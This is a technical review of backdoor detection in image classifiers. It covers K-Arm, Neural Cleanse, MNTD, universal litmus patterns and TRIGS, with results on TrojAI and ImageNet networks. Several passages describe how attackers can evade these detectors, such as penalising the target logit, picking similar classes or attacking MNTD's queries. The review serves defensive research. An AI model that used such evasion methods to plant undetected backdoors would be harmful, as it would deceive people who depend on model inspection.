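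The exact value of β doesn't seem to matter much. In a test on 40 networks from round 2, detection accuracy was stable for values from 100 to 1,000,000. The stable accuracy at β = 100 also suggests that the experiments used the corrected sign. The size term almost vanishes at that value, so the printed formula would have given most turns to the arms making the least progress.

The random picks give a neglected arm another chance, but they help only when there are few arms. With 20 arms, each has a 1.5% chance of a random pick per turn, and about a 53% chance of at least one in 50 turns. With 529 arms, the chance over 50 turns is less than 3%.

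### A fixed size threshold

The search stops when it finds a small enough trigger or runs out of time. K-Arm flags the network if the smallest trigger is below a fixed size, 300 for TrojAI networks and 350 for ImageNet ones. The paper defines the mask with a separate value for each of the three colour channels, so a size of 300 corresponds to a fully covered square of 10×10 pixels, compared with 224×224 for a whole image in TrojAI's round 1.

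Neural Cleanse's anomaly index wouldn't work well for K-Arm, because comparing trigger sizes across classes is fair only if every class has been fully searched, and K-Arm leaves most searches unfinished by design. A fixed threshold also avoids the problem of having too few clean classes to compare. But the right threshold may depend on the images and the type of network, and setting it requires some networks already known to be clean or backdoored. In the test on 40 networks, thresholds from 300 to 500 gave about 91% accuracy, while lower ones missed many backdoors.

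PurduePAML's released code, *K-Arm Backdoor Optimization*, has separate size limits for different types of backdoor. Its default settings reach 90% accuracy on TrojAI's round 3, but the developers caution that other types of model may need different settings.

### Removing arms before the search

Two warm-up turns per arm cost little with 5 classes but a lot with 1,000. Shen and colleagues estimate the average number of turns that K-Arm needs to finish the target's trigger as

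2K + (R − 2) / ((1 − ε)p + ε/K)

Here K is the number of arms, R is the number of turns the target's arm needs, and p is the probability that this arm has the highest score. Suppose R = 50 and p = 0.5. With 1,000 arms, the warm-up takes 2,000 turns and the rest of the search takes about 137. Searching every arm fully would take 50,000 turns. If K-Arm could start with only 20 arms, the total would fall to about 172 turns.

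The formula treats p as constant, although the true target often scores badly at first. It also applies only to backdoored networks, because a clean network has no planted trigger to find and the search normally continues until time runs out.

K-Arm therefore removes unpromising arms before the warm-up. This pre-screening uses the network's logits, the raw class scores that it converts into probabilities. The stamped images that an attacker labels as the target class still contain features of their original classes, so the network learns to associate these features slightly with the target. This tends to make the target's logit fairly high even on images without the trigger.

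A universal arm passes pre-screening if its target is among the top 25% of classes by logit on at least 65% of all clean images. A label-specific arm passes if its target is in the top 25% on at least 90% of the victim class's images. On ImageNet, pre-screening reduced the universal arms from 1,000 to 20. Pre-screening needs only the network's outputs for each clean image, so it takes far less computation than searching for a trigger.

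The 90% rule can be too strict when there are few images. In round 4, TrojAI supplied two to five images per class, so a pair had to pass on every image to reach 90%. For one network in that round, pre-screening kept 13 of 342 victim-target pairs but dropped the true pair, because the target was in the top 25% on only 60% of the victim's images.

An attacker can also try to defeat pre-screening. Shen and colleagues trained backdoored CIFAR-10 networks with a penalty that lowered the target class's logit on clean images of the victim classes. The table shows the results for increasingly large penalties.

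| Penalty strength | Accuracy on clean images | Attack success rate | Backdoors detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 99.0% | 100% |
| 1 | 78.1% | 99.4% | 100% |
| 10 | 71.4% | 92.9% | 70% |
| 100 | 65.5% | 92.6% | 40% |

The attack can hide most of the backdoors, but the networks lose so much accuracy that a buyer might reject them anyway. At a strength of 1,000, the trigger no longer worked. These results cover one simple attack on pre-screening, and the researchers left attacks on the scheduler and the trigger search to future work.

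Pre-screening can sometimes detect a backdoor by itself. In an input-aware attack, the trigger differs from image to image, so the target class may not have an unusually small trigger that works on all of them. Shen and colleagues tested four backdoored networks of this kind on CIFAR-10 and four on German traffic signs. When they raised the 65% requirement to 70%, the logit rankings identified all eight and flagged no clean networks.

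### Separating planted triggers from natural features

A search for small triggers also finds features that no attacker planted. Adding a dog's nose to a picture of a cat may make a clean network output "dog". In one clean round 4 network, K-Arm found a small pattern that made the network classify one traffic sign as another. The pattern looked like the symbol in the middle of the second sign. Neural Cleanse and ABS both reported this network as backdoored.

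To correct for this, K-Arm also searches in the opposite direction, from target to victim. If two signs differ only in a small symbol, a small change should turn either into the other. A label-specific backdoor works only from victim to target, so changing the target into the victim should take a much larger trigger. K-Arm divides the score of each victim-target pair by the score of the reverse pair, and gives turns to the pairs with the highest ratios.

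Suppose the trigger from victim to target has size 250 and the reverse trigger has size 2,500. Without the shrinkage term, the two scores are 400 and 40, a ratio of 10. If the reverse trigger instead has size 280, the ratio is about 1.1, which suggests a natural feature. K-Arm applies this test only to label-specific arms because, according to Shen and colleagues, the confusion rarely occurs with universal ones.

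The test fails when the victim and target classes look alike. In one backdoored round 2 network, the two signs differed only in the central symbol. The triggers in both directions shrank at the same pace and the ratio stayed close to 1, so K-Arm used most of its turns on a different pair and reported the network as clean. An attacker who knew about the test could choose two similar classes to evade it.

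In the published method, the ratio affects which pairs get turns, but the final decision depends only on size. A natural feature that is already smaller than 300 after the warm-up would therefore cause a false alarm regardless of its ratio. PurduePAML lists a "ratio" limit alongside the limits for universal and label-specific backdoors, so the released program may also check symmetry at the end.

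Ex-Ray, another method from the Purdue team, checks triggers that a detector has found. As Reese and colleagues describe, it first looks for the smallest set of neurons that separates the victim class from the target class. Swapping these neurons' activations between images of the two classes swaps the network's predictions. Ex-Ray then finds the set that separates victim images with the trigger from those without it. If the two sets largely overlap, the trigger is only adding ordinary features of the target class, and Ex-Ray dismisses it as natural. Adding Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of ABS by 17–41% and that of Neural Cleanse by 25%.

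### Natural trojans in the TrojAI networks

Reese and colleagues use the term "natural trojans" for weaknesses that a network picks up from its ordinary training data, such as always associating cows with grass. An attacker could exploit these weaknesses much like a planted backdoor. A test team from Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory looked for them in clean networks that at least half of the competing teams' best detectors had wrongly flagged. These wrongly flagged networks made up 7 of the 50 clean networks in round 1, 2 of 72 in round 2, 11 of 144 in round 3 and 6 of 144 in round 4.

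In round 4, the only setting that clearly distinguished these networks was the strength of their adversarial training, which is training on images altered to fool the network. The Purdue team, however, says natural triggers are common in networks trained without it, like those in round 2. Both findings could be right, because a clean network can contain many natural triggers without misleading most detectors, especially if teams designed their detectors to discount them.

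The Johns Hopkins team also tried to create natural triggers, using networks from round 11. They optimised small patches to make each network misclassify images of a randomly chosen class. The patches were placed on the sign and were similar in size to the planted polygons. Success rates were similar for clean and backdoored networks, except that some patches worked unusually well on backdoored ones. In many of these cases, the optimisation had rediscovered the backdoor. Among patches that had success rates above 80% and were optimised for a victim class of a planted trigger, 73% led to the same target class as that trigger.

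After the team removed the patches that overlapped with planted triggers, none of the remaining small patches on the sign worked more than 80% of the time, while planted triggers worked almost every time. Reese and colleagues conclude that natural vulnerabilities didn't appear to be distorting the programme's scores. The low success rates are also encouraging for K-Arm, because it accepts a trigger only if it works on at least 99% of images.

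Round 11 was an easy case, though. Its networks were adversarially trained, and only 1 of its 108 clean networks was misjudged by at least half of the teams. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about networks like those in round 2, where checking for natural features made a large difference to K-Arm's results.

### Results on 3,231 TrojAI networks

Shen and colleagues compared detectors on networks from the training sets of the first four rounds, with each round generally harder than the last. Round 1 networks had 5 classes and only universal backdoors. Networks in rounds 2 and 3 had 5 to 25 classes and either universal or label-specific backdoors. Round 4 had only label-specific backdoors and up to 44 classes, which gives up to 1,892 possible source-target pairs. Some of its triggers worked only in a certain colour or position.

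The comparison included every clean network and every network with a polygon trigger. It left out filter triggers because some of the detectors couldn't handle them. The table shows the AUC and, in brackets, the average time per network in seconds.

| Detector | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 0.73 (624) | none (over 30,000) | none (over 30,000) | none (over 30,000) |
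| Neural Cleanse with early choice | 0.72 (508) | 0.54 (3,708) | 0.61 (3,483) | 0.55 (3,210) |
| ABS | 0.70 (543) | 0.57 (1,527) | 0.56 (1,435) | 0.55 (525) |
| K-Arm, scheduler only | 0.90 (276) | 0.77 (1,957) | 0.80 (1,740) | 0.81 (1,624) |
| K-Arm with pre-screening | not tested | 0.76 (141) | 0.80 (166) | 0.79 (111) |
| K-Arm with pre-screening and symmetry | not tested | 0.89 (341) | 0.91 (291) | 0.89 (204) |

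AUC is a better guide here than accuracy. Leaving out filter triggers removed many backdoored networks but no clean ones, so about 70% of the remaining networks in rounds 2 to 4 were clean. A detector that labeled every network clean would therefore have been right about 70% of the time. ABS had an accuracy of 79% in round 4, but its AUC of 0.55 is barely better than guessing. The full version of K-Arm had accuracies of 89–91% in those rounds, with similar AUCs.

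Pre-screening made K-Arm 10 to 15 times faster and lowered its AUC by at most 0.02. The symmetry test roughly doubled the time K-Arm took but raised its AUC by 0.10 to 0.13. Without the symmetry test, K-Arm would have missed the competition's target for cross-entropy loss. In rounds 2 to 4, most of the time saved came from pre-screening rather than from the scheduler that K-Arm is named after, and much of the gain in AUC came from the symmetry test.

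The scheduler's own contribution is less clear. In round 1, K-Arm had an AUC of 0.90 without either addition, compared with 0.73 for Neural Cleanse, which searches every class in full. Shen and colleagues argue that the full search makes Neural Cleanse less accurate because it shrinks the triggers of clean classes until they look planted. But K-Arm also judges triggers by a fixed threshold, which may suit five-class networks better than Neural Cleanse's comparison of five trigger sizes. The experiment didn't test the scheduler and the threshold separately.

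The version of early choice in this comparison also differs from the original. Wang and colleagues wait until the ranking of classes settles before choosing. Shen and colleagues choose after ten epochs, or later if a class has no working trigger by then, and they keep 3 of the 5 classes in round 1 and 20% of the classes or pairs in the later rounds. Waiting longer might have kept the true target more often, but would also have been slower.

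Other detectors came closer to K-Arm in round 1. DLTND, which compares the adversarial examples of clean and backdoored networks, had an AUC of 0.86 but took four times as long as K-Arm. In the later rounds its AUC was at most 0.65. Reese and colleagues say that K-Arm cuts scanning time by 62–99% compared with ABS and Neural Cleanse, but only that it can "slightly improve accuracy", which is a much more modest claim than the gaps in the table suggest.

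K-Arm can still miss the true target. In about 10% of the backdoored networks that Shen and colleagues tracked, the true target never had the smallest trigger, however long the search continued. They studied two failures in detail: the round 4 network whose true pair didn't pass pre-screening, and the round 2 network whose victim and target signs looked alike.

### Results on ImageNet

ImageNet networks are harder for the method because they have 1,000 classes. Shen and colleagues tested universal backdoors using seven networks with the same architecture, all backdoored with the Trojan Attack. For label-specific backdoors, they used six networks with different architectures, backdoored with a hidden-trigger attack, which doesn't put the visible trigger in the training images. They mixed each group with seven clean networks. The table gives accuracy and approximate time per network.

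| Detector | Universal backdoors | Label-specific backdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 71% (61 hours) | did not finish |
| Neural Cleanse with early choice | 64% (12 hours) | 54% (48 hours) |
| ABS | 100% (82 minutes) | 100% (108 hours) |
| K-Arm, scheduler only | 88% (5 hours) | 85% (24 hours) |
| K-Arm with pre-screening | 100% (4 minutes) | 85% (33 minutes) |
| K-Arm with pre-screening and symmetry | not tested | 100% (67 minutes) |

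ABS was as accurate as the best version of K-Arm on both groups, but K-Arm was about 20 times faster on universal backdoors and nearly 100 times faster on label-specific ones. Pre-screening also improved accuracy on universal backdoors, perhaps because it removed clean classes that would otherwise have produced small natural triggers.

With only 13 or 14 networks in each group, one mistake changes the accuracy by 7 or 8 percentage points. The threshold was also 350, slightly different from the one for TrojAI. Shen and colleagues report tests of different thresholds only on TrojAI networks, so it's unclear how sensitive the perfect ImageNet scores are to this choice.

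### The TrojAI leaderboard

On the leaderboard, K-Arm ranked first in rounds 1 and 3 and second in rounds 2 and 4. Its AUC was 0.90 or 0.91 in each round, and it took 201 to 290 seconds per network. Neural Cleanse ran out of time in all four rounds.

Shen and colleagues say in their introduction that K-Arm met the competition's target in every round, but in their results section they say it did so in three of the four. The figures support the results section, since K-Arm's cross-entropy losses were 0.30, 0.35, 0.29 and 0.33, and it narrowly missed the target of about 0.35 in round 2. Reese and colleagues list a loss of 0.34 for Purdue in that round, which would have met the target, but that figure may be for a different submission.

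These ranks are weaker evidence for the K-Arm algorithm than they appear, because the leaderboard included filter triggers. Judging by the sizes of the training sets, more than half of the backdoored networks in rounds 2 to 4 had filter triggers. If the test sets had the same mix, a detector that ranked every polygon network correctly but guessed on the filter networks would have an AUC of about 0.72. Purdue's entries scored at least 0.90, so they must have detected many filter triggers too. Shen and colleagues place filter triggers outside K-Arm's scope, which suggests that the entries used more than the published algorithm.

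## How does MNTD learn from shadow models to spot a backdoor?

Neural Cleanse and K-Arm search for the trigger, so they depend on assumptions about what a trigger looks like. MNTD instead trains a second classifier on shadow models to recognise a backdoor from a network's outputs on a few specially made images. To inspect a suspect model, the defender feeds it the same images and gives its outputs to the second classifier.

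### Training clean shadow models

The defender starts with a small set of clean, labelled images for the suspect model's task. They train each clean shadow model on this set from different random initial weights, so the models vary somewhat, as networks trained without a backdoor do.

In the released code, the set is 2% of the original training data, which is 1,200 digits for MNIST or 1,000 photographs for CIFAR-10. With only about 100 photographs per class, a network can't learn the CIFAR-10 task well. When Qiu and colleagues reran the code, the clean CIFAR-10 shadow models averaged 39% accuracy, while the clean suspect models, which trained on half of the full data, averaged 61%. The gap was smaller on MNIST, where the shadow models averaged 95% and the suspect models 98.5%. Xu and colleagues say that shadow models don't have to be as accurate as the suspect model, because they only have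 to show how a backdoor changes a network's outputs.

Shadow and suspect models get the same amount of training, however. Shadow models are trained for 100 passes through the small set, and suspect models for 4 passes through the large one. With batches of 100 images, a clean CIFAR-10 network of either kind gets 1,000 weight updates.

### Jumbo learning

A defender who knew the attacker's exact trigger could use it to train shadow models. Xu and colleagues tested this ideal case in an earlier version of the MNTD paper, and the AUC was at least 0.996 on every image task. A real defender doesn't know the trigger, so they train the backdoored shadow models on a wide random sample of triggers, a method they call jumbo learning.

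"Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis", which introduced MNTD, argues that the defender doesn't need to copy the attacker's training method. Attackers can insert a backdoor by poisoning the data or altering the weights, but either way they activate it by adding a pattern to the input. Two networks that respond in the same way to the same trigger are roughly equivalent for the detector, so the defender can use simple data poisoning to imitate many kinds of attack.

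The stamping formula has one more term than the formula in Neural Cleanse:

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·((1 − α)·t + α·x)

Here t is the pattern value that Neural Cleanse calls Δ, and α is the transparency. Each mask value is 0 or 1. Every stamped image gets the same new label, the target class, so all of these shadow models have universal backdoors.

Collecting the terms in x gives

x′ = (1 − m(1 − α))·x + m(1 − α)·t

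This is the Neural Cleanse formula with m(1 − α) as the mask. For example, where m is 1, a transparency of 0.8 has the same effect as a Neural Cleanse mask value of 0.2.

The formula covers patch attacks, where the mask is 1 on a small block of pixels and α is 0, and blending attacks, where the mask is 1 everywhere and α is high. The jumbo sample includes both, but most of its triggers are small patches, each a single connected block.

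For each backdoored shadow model, the defender draws a random mask, pattern, transparency, target class and poisoning rate p. The defender then applies the BadNets recipe to a randomly chosen fraction p of the clean images and trains a new network.

With 1,000 clean images and a poisoning rate of 10%, the network trains on 1,100 images. The originals stay in the set with their correct labels, so the network learns to classify images correctly when the trigger is absent.

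The resulting backdoors are weaker than those in most attack papers. In the rerun by Qiu and colleagues, the triggers worked 82% of the time in the CIFAR-10 shadow models and 86% in the MNIST ones. The backdoored models were about one percentage point less accurate on clean images than the clean shadow models.

### Turning a network into 100 numbers

The second classifier takes an input of fixed size, but networks can have different numbers of layers and weights. Even two networks with the same structure can do the same computation with their neurons in a different order, so their weights may not line up. MNTD therefore uses only the networks' outputs instead of their weights.

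The defender feeds each shadow model the same k images, called queries, and joins the outputs into one list:

R = [f(x₁), f(x₂), …, f(x_k)]

Each output f(x) contains one number per class. Xu and colleagues use 10 queries, so a ten-class network gives a list of 10 × 10 = 100 numbers. They found that the exact number of queries made little difference.

The paper describes these outputs as confidence scores, but Qiu and colleagues found that the released code uses logits. A defender with black-box access normally sees only probabilities. The logarithms of these probabilities differ from the logits by an unknown constant that is the same for every class in a given output, so most of the information is still available. However, the defender would have to use log-probabilities when training the second classifier as well as when running it.

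### The meta-classifier

The second classifier, or meta-classifier, is a two-layer neural network that takes the list of 100 numbers and returns a score. It trains on the shadow models by minimising the cross-entropy between its scores and the shadow models' labels.

The two layers are useful because the target class varies between shadow models. Suppose that three-class networks give these probabilities for one query:

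| Network | Class A | Class B | Class C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Backdoor with target A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Backdoor with target B | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Backdoor with target C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

A classifier with one layer computes a weighted sum of these probabilities. The three backdoored rows average to the clean row, so whatever the weights, the clean network's sum equals the average of the other three. It can't be lower than all of them, so no threshold will separate the clean network from the rest.

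A hidden layer solves the problem. One unit can output how far class A's probability exceeds 0.5, or zero if it doesn't, and two more units can do the same for B and C. Their outputs add up to 0.3 for every backdoored network and 0 for the clean one.

The training labels only mark each shadow model as clean or backdoored, so the meta-classifier can use any consistent difference between the two groups, including side effects of poisoning. For example, the backdoored shadow models train on more images because the stamped copies are added to the clean set.

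Xu and colleagues also tried a one-class variant that needs only clean shadow models, but it did little better than guessing on some tasks.

### Tuning the queries

A backdoor is meant to stay hidden on ordinary pictures, so clean and backdoored networks may give almost the same output for them. MNTD therefore makes its own queries, which start as random noise. During training, gradient descent adjusts the queries' pixels together with the meta-classifier's weights to minimise the same loss.

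The idea comes from Oh, Augustin and colleagues (2017), who tried to find out how a hidden network was built in *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks*. They trained 10,000 digit classifiers that differed in 12 ways, such as the number of layers, the training algorithm and the share of the data used. They then trained a "metamodel" to predict these properties from the networks' outputs on 100 images. With ordinary digit images, its average accuracy was 73.4%, compared with 34.9% for guessing. Tuning the images along with the metamodel raised it to 80.1%.

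Oh and colleagues also tuned a single image so that a digit classifier would output "1" if it contained a max-pooling layer, a common component that shrinks the image inside the network, and "0" if it didn't. The output was right 94.8% of the time on networks they hadn't used to make the image.

Tuning a query requires knowing how a small change to each pixel would affect the loss. For query x_j, the chain rule gives

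∂L/∂x_j = Σᵢ Jᵢ(x_j)ᵀ · ∂Lᵢ/∂fᵢ(x_j)

The sum runs over the shadow models, and Lᵢ is the loss for shadow model i. The last factor measures how the loss changes with that model's output, and it depends on the meta-classifier. The matrix Jᵢ measures how the output changes with the pixels. Computing Jᵢ requires the weights of shadow model i, which the defender has because they trained the model.

MNTD tunes its queries on the shadow models before the defender inspects the suspect model. The suspect model then only has to process the 10 query images and return its outputs. MNTD can therefore inspect a black-box model, whereas Neural Cleanse and K-Arm have to compute gradients through the suspect model.

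The tuned queries hint at what MNTD detects. In one test on MNIST, Xu and colleagues gave every backdoored shadow model the same trigger in the bottom right corner. A similar pattern appeared in the same corner of a tuned query, although nothing in the training specified the trigger's shape or position. With jumbo learning, the queries contained small local patterns that didn't match any one trigger. The researchers suggest this is because most sampled triggers are small patches.

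Tuning the queries helps more on some tasks than on others. Using untuned queries lowered the AUC by as much as 30%, according to the published paper. In the earlier version, which lists results by task, tuning helped little on images. On CIFAR-10, it raised the AUC from 0.961 to 0.995 for patches and from 0.952 to 0.954 for blended triggers, and on MNIST the AUC was 1 with or without tuning. The largest gain was on a set of film reviews, where the AUC rose from 0.63 to 0.96.

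### Results on patches and blended triggers

For the main experiments, Xu and colleagues trained 2,048 clean and 2,048 backdoored shadow models for each dataset. They tested the meta-classifier on 256 clean and 256 backdoored suspect models for each type of attack.

| Suspect models | AUC |
|---|---|
| MNIST, patch | 0.998 |
| MNIST, blended | 0.9999 |
| CIFAR-10, patch | 0.920 |
| CIFAR-10, blended | 0.955 |

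Clean and backdoored suspect models can be paired in 65,536 ways. MNTD ranked about 150 of these pairs wrongly for MNIST patches and about 5,300 for CIFAR-10 patches. The method also worked on speech, electricity records and film reviews, and its AUC averaged 0.97 over all nine image and non-image tests.

These results are close to a best case because the suspect models had the same architecture as the shadow models, and their triggers came from the two families in the jumbo sample.

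The lower scores on CIFAR-10 may be partly due to the poor shadow models. In the earlier version of the paper, the defender had 10% of the training data instead of 2%. With that data, the clean CIFAR-10 shadow models were 52% accurate, and the AUC for patches was 0.995 instead of 0.920. Other parts of the experiment may have changed between the versions, so the extra data may not fully explain the difference.

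### Using fewer shadow models

MNTD can work with far fewer shadow models. Xu and colleagues report good results on patch triggers with 128 clean and 128 backdoored models, one-sixteenth of the full number, though the AUC kept rising as they added more. In the earlier version of the paper, they describe even 16 of each as enough for a good result on CIFAR-10.

Training on so few shadow models risks overfitting. Ten colour queries of 32×32 pixels contain 30,720 adjustable values, 120 times the number of shadow models when there are only 256. Training could therefore find queries that happen to separate those networks but work less well on new ones. A small set of shadow models also covers fewer of the possible triggers, positions and target classes.

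### Universal Litmus Patterns

Kolouri, Saha and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Litmus Patterns*, developed a method very similar to MNTD. They also train many clean and backdoored networks, use them to tune a few input images, and classify a new network by its outputs on those images, which they call universal litmus patterns (ULPs).

With M patterns z₁ to z_M and N training networks, the method minimises

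Σₙ L(h(fₙ(z₁), …, fₙ(z_M)), cₙ) + λ·Σₘ R(zₘ)

Here fₙ(z) is the list of logits that network n gives for pattern z, cₙ is that network's model label, and h is the classifier. The first sum is the same kind of loss as in MNTD. The second, weighted by λ, penalises differences between neighbouring pixels to keep the patterns smooth.

Kolouri and colleagues also switch off random parts of the training networks while tuning the patterns, a technique called dropout. They hope this makes the patterns less dependent on the details of any one network.

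The classifier h has only one layer, so it computes a weighted sum. This sum is more useful with logits than with probabilities because logits don't have to add up to a fixed total. For example, if a backdoor raises the target's logit without lowering the others, even an unweighted sum will rise, whichever class is the target.

The networks also differ from those in MNTD. Kolouri and colleagues trained roughly 1,000 to 2,000 networks for each dataset and architecture, about half of them with backdoors, and aimed for nearly the best accuracy then possible. All the backdoors were label-specific patches. They used 10 triggers for the training networks and another 10 for the test networks, so the test triggers were new to the detector. On traffic signs and Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes, the victim-target pairs in the test networks were also new.

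The table compares the AUC for tuned patterns with the AUC for 10 images of random noise, using the same kind of classifier.

| Networks | 10 noise images | 1 pattern | 5 patterns | 10 patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Traffic signs, VGG-like | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Traffic signs, ResNet-like | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
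| Tiny ImageNet | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

One pattern is often too few, but more than five add little. Tuning also matters much more here than in the earlier MNTD experiments, where untuned queries already gave an AUC of at least 0.95 on CIFAR-10. The simpler classifier may explain some of the difference, since it can't make up for uninformative images. Label-specific backdoors may also affect a network's outputs less than universal ones do. Neither paper tested these explanations.

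The patterns also detected lightly poisoned networks, at least on MNIST. Kolouri and colleagues lowered the ratio of poisoned to clean training images from 50% to 1%. Detection with five tuned patterns stayed above 95%, while detection with noise images fell to almost 60%.

Their explanation is that each pattern turns into many possible triggers. Image classifiers respond to a feature in much the same way wherever it appears, so a backdoored network is likely to react to at least one of these triggers. The small local patterns in MNTD's tuned queries fit this explanation, but neither paper tests it directly.

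### A separate set of images for each model

MNTD and ULPs use the same images for every suspect model. *TRIGS* (Hussein, Janakiraman and AbdAlmageed, 2023) also trains a classifier on networks known to be clean or backdoored, but it computes a new set of images for each network. For each class, it starts from random noise and adjusts one image to make the class's logit as high as possible and another to make it as low as possible, so a network with K classes gives 2K images.

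Hussein and colleagues expect the trigger to leave traces in many of these images. For instance, adding the trigger may be the easiest way to lower the logit of a non-target class in a backdoored network. The classifier uses these traces to detect backdoors. For networks with many classes, its input can be 11 statistics for each pixel position, such as the mean and median across all the images, so the input doesn't grow with the number of classes.

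Computing the images normally requires gradients through the suspect model, so the main version of TRIGS needs white-box access. The researchers say the approach can also work with black-box access.

### MNTD-robust

Xu and colleagues report that an attacker who knows the queries and the meta-classifier can make backdoored models that plain MNTD classifies as clean more than 99% of the time. They therefore designed MNTD-robust, which adds randomness that the attacker can't predict.

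In MNTD-robust, the defender gives the meta-classifier random weights and never trains them. The defender trains only the query images, so that this random meta-classifier gives high scores to backdoored shadow models and low scores to clean ones. This can work because the queries have thousands of adjustable pixels. The single tuned image that revealed max-pooling layers also worked without a trained classifier.

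The defender has to draw the meta-classifier's random weights after the attacker has finished the model. The queries depend on these weights, so even an attacker who has the same shadow models doesn't know which queries the defender will use. Training the shadow models takes most of the computing time, but the defender can reuse them and only has to tune new queries. The defender can also use one random meta-classifier to test a batch of suspect models, as long as they draw its weights after all the models are finished.

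The table gives AUCs from the earlier version of the paper, so the scores for plain MNTD differ from the published ones. In the last column, the attacker knows how MNTD-robust works and tries to evade it.

| Suspect models | Plain MNTD | MNTD-robust | MNTD-robust under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, patch | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.877 |
| MNIST, blended | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.820 |
| CIFAR-10, patch | 0.995 | 0.970 | 0.949 |
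| CIFAR-10, blended | 0.954 | 0.844 | 0.748 |

Xu and colleagues say that the random weights reduce accuracy only slightly when nobody is trying to evade the detector. This is true in three of the four rows, but the AUC falls by 0.11 for blended triggers on CIFAR-10. Under attack, MNTD-robust has an AUC of 0.75, which means it still ranks most pairs of clean and backdoored models correctly but gets one in four wrong.

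The protection is weakest against the Trojan Attack, which retrains only a small part of a finished network. Under attack, the AUC for these backdoors was 0.70 on MNIST and 0.59 on CIFAR-10. Xu and colleagues suspect that the tuned queries are similar for these models whatever the random weights, which would make them easier for an attacker to predict.

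## What data, labels and access does each detector need?

MNTD doesn't need the weights of the network it inspects, but the defender must first train thousands of other networks. Neural Cleanse and K-Arm need the weights but don't require this training. The table compares the detectors' requirements under the settings in their original papers.

| Requirement | Neural Cleanse | K-Arm | MNTD |
|---|---|---|---|
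| Clean images | Full training set in the main tests; half the test images also worked | Fewer than 20 per class | 2% of the training set (1,200 for MNIST, 1,000 for CIFAR-10) |
| Image labels | Assumed, but a universal search hardly uses them | Yes | Yes, to train the shadow models |
| Model labels | None to run | None to run | 4,096 networks for training and 512 for validation, all made by the defender |
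| Access to weights | Yes | Yes | No, only outputs |
| Knowledge of architecture | Comes with the weights | Comes with the weights | Assumed in the main tests |
| Assumptions about the attack | Small trigger, few target classes, universal unless the search covers pairs | Small trigger, universal or label-specific | Resembles a random sample of universal backdoors, mostly small patches |
| Calibration | Anomaly index of 2, from a statistical assumption | Trigger size of 300 or 350; settings examined on 40 networks of known status | No threshold given; results reported as AUC |
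| Cost per model | 57 seconds (MNIST); 5.2 hours with 1,283 classes | 204 to 341 seconds (TrojAI rounds 2 to 4) | 0.003 seconds (MNIST) |
| Cost in advance | None | None to run | About 14 hours (MNIST) |

Most of these running times come from different tasks and graphics cards. The MNIST times for Neural Cleanse and MNTD are directly comparable, because Xu and colleagues measured both on the same card.

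Two published comparisons leave out model labels. *BARBIE* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) rates twelve detectors on whether they need clean data, poisoned data or knowledge of the attacker, and on which attacks they can handle. Neural Cleanse and MNTD get the same marks in every column. Xu and colleagues' table shows that Neural Cleanse needs the weights and MNTD doesn't, but it has no column for shadow models or computing time.

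### Clean images and architecture

K-Arm needs the fewest images, under 200 for a ten-class network. It does need their labels, to choose the right images for each arm.

Wang and colleagues also assume that the defender has correctly labelled images, but mention them as a way to test the network's accuracy. The loss in their universal search compares the network's output with the candidate class, not the image's correct class, so the search needs labels only to leave out images that already belong to the candidate class. Xiang and colleagues used the search successfully with 20 images per class, so it doesn't need a whole training set.

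MNTD needs more images because the defender has to train networks on them. For networks that classify ImageNet photographs as dogs or cats, Xu and colleagues raised the defender's share from 2% to 10% of the training set, or 2,000 photographs, because these networks are harder to train. The images don't have to come from the suspect model's training data. Once the defender has tuned the queries, inspecting a network requires no clean images.

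An unknown architecture is a problem only for MNTD, because a defender who has the weights also has the network's structure. In MNTD's main tests, the shadow models have the same architecture as the suspect model, but a defender with black-box access may not know that architecture. Xu and colleagues suggest that the defender could first infer it from the network's outputs, as Oh and colleagues did with digit classifiers. Xu and colleagues also tested MNTD on architectures that none of the shadow models used. Shen and colleagues tried ULPs, the method most like MNTD, only on round 1 of TrojAI, because the later rounds mixed more architectures than ULPs could handle.

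### MNTD's guess about attackers

For MNTD, the defender puts backdoors in some of the shadow models and so knows how to label each one. This removes the need for a collection of backdoored networks from real attacks, but the defender still has to guess what real attackers do when choosing which backdoors to use.

For images, Xu and colleagues made this guess by drawing the attack settings at random. A trigger has a 20% chance of covering the whole image, with a transparency between 0.8 and 0.95. Otherwise it is a square between 2×2 and 5×5 pixels in a random position. A quarter of these squares are opaque, and the rest have a transparency between 0.5 and 0.8. Between 5% and 50% of the images are poisoned.

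| Trigger in the shadow models | Share |
|---|---|
| Faint pattern over the whole image | 20% |
| Opaque small square | 20% |
| Partly transparent small square | 60% |

These draws are an assumption about the attack strategy, although a broad one, so Xu and colleagues' claim that MNTD makes no such assumption is too strong. The assumption fitted the main tests very well, because the attackers' patches were opaque squares of the same sizes and their blended triggers had the same range of transparency. Xu and colleagues did keep the exact settings of the test attacks out of the shadow models, so the meta-classifier couldn't memorise them.

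If a new kind of trigger appears, the defender can widen the sample to include it, as Xu and colleagues propose. But someone has to discover it first, and the defender then has to train more shadow models.

### What the backdoored shadow models add

The one-class version of MNTD trains only on clean shadow models, so it needs no assumptions about attackers. Comparing it with the standard version shows how much the backdoored examples help. The meta-classifier learns to score clean models above a cut-off ρ, and training also makes ρ as high as possible. A network that scores well below ρ is suspicious because it is unlike the clean examples.

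The table compares the AUC of this version with that of the standard one, which Xu and colleagues call jumbo MNTD.

| Suspect models | One-class | Jumbo |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, patch | 0.616 | 0.998 |
| MNIST, blended | 0.5 or less | 0.9999 |
| CIFAR-10, patch | 0.640 | 0.920 |
| CIFAR-10, blended | 0.738 | 0.955 |

For MNIST patches, the one-class version misranks about 25,000 of the 65,536 pairs of one clean and one backdoored model, while the jumbo version misranks about 150. This improvement comes from training on 2,048 backdoored shadow models, which take about 6.8 hours to train at 12 seconds each.

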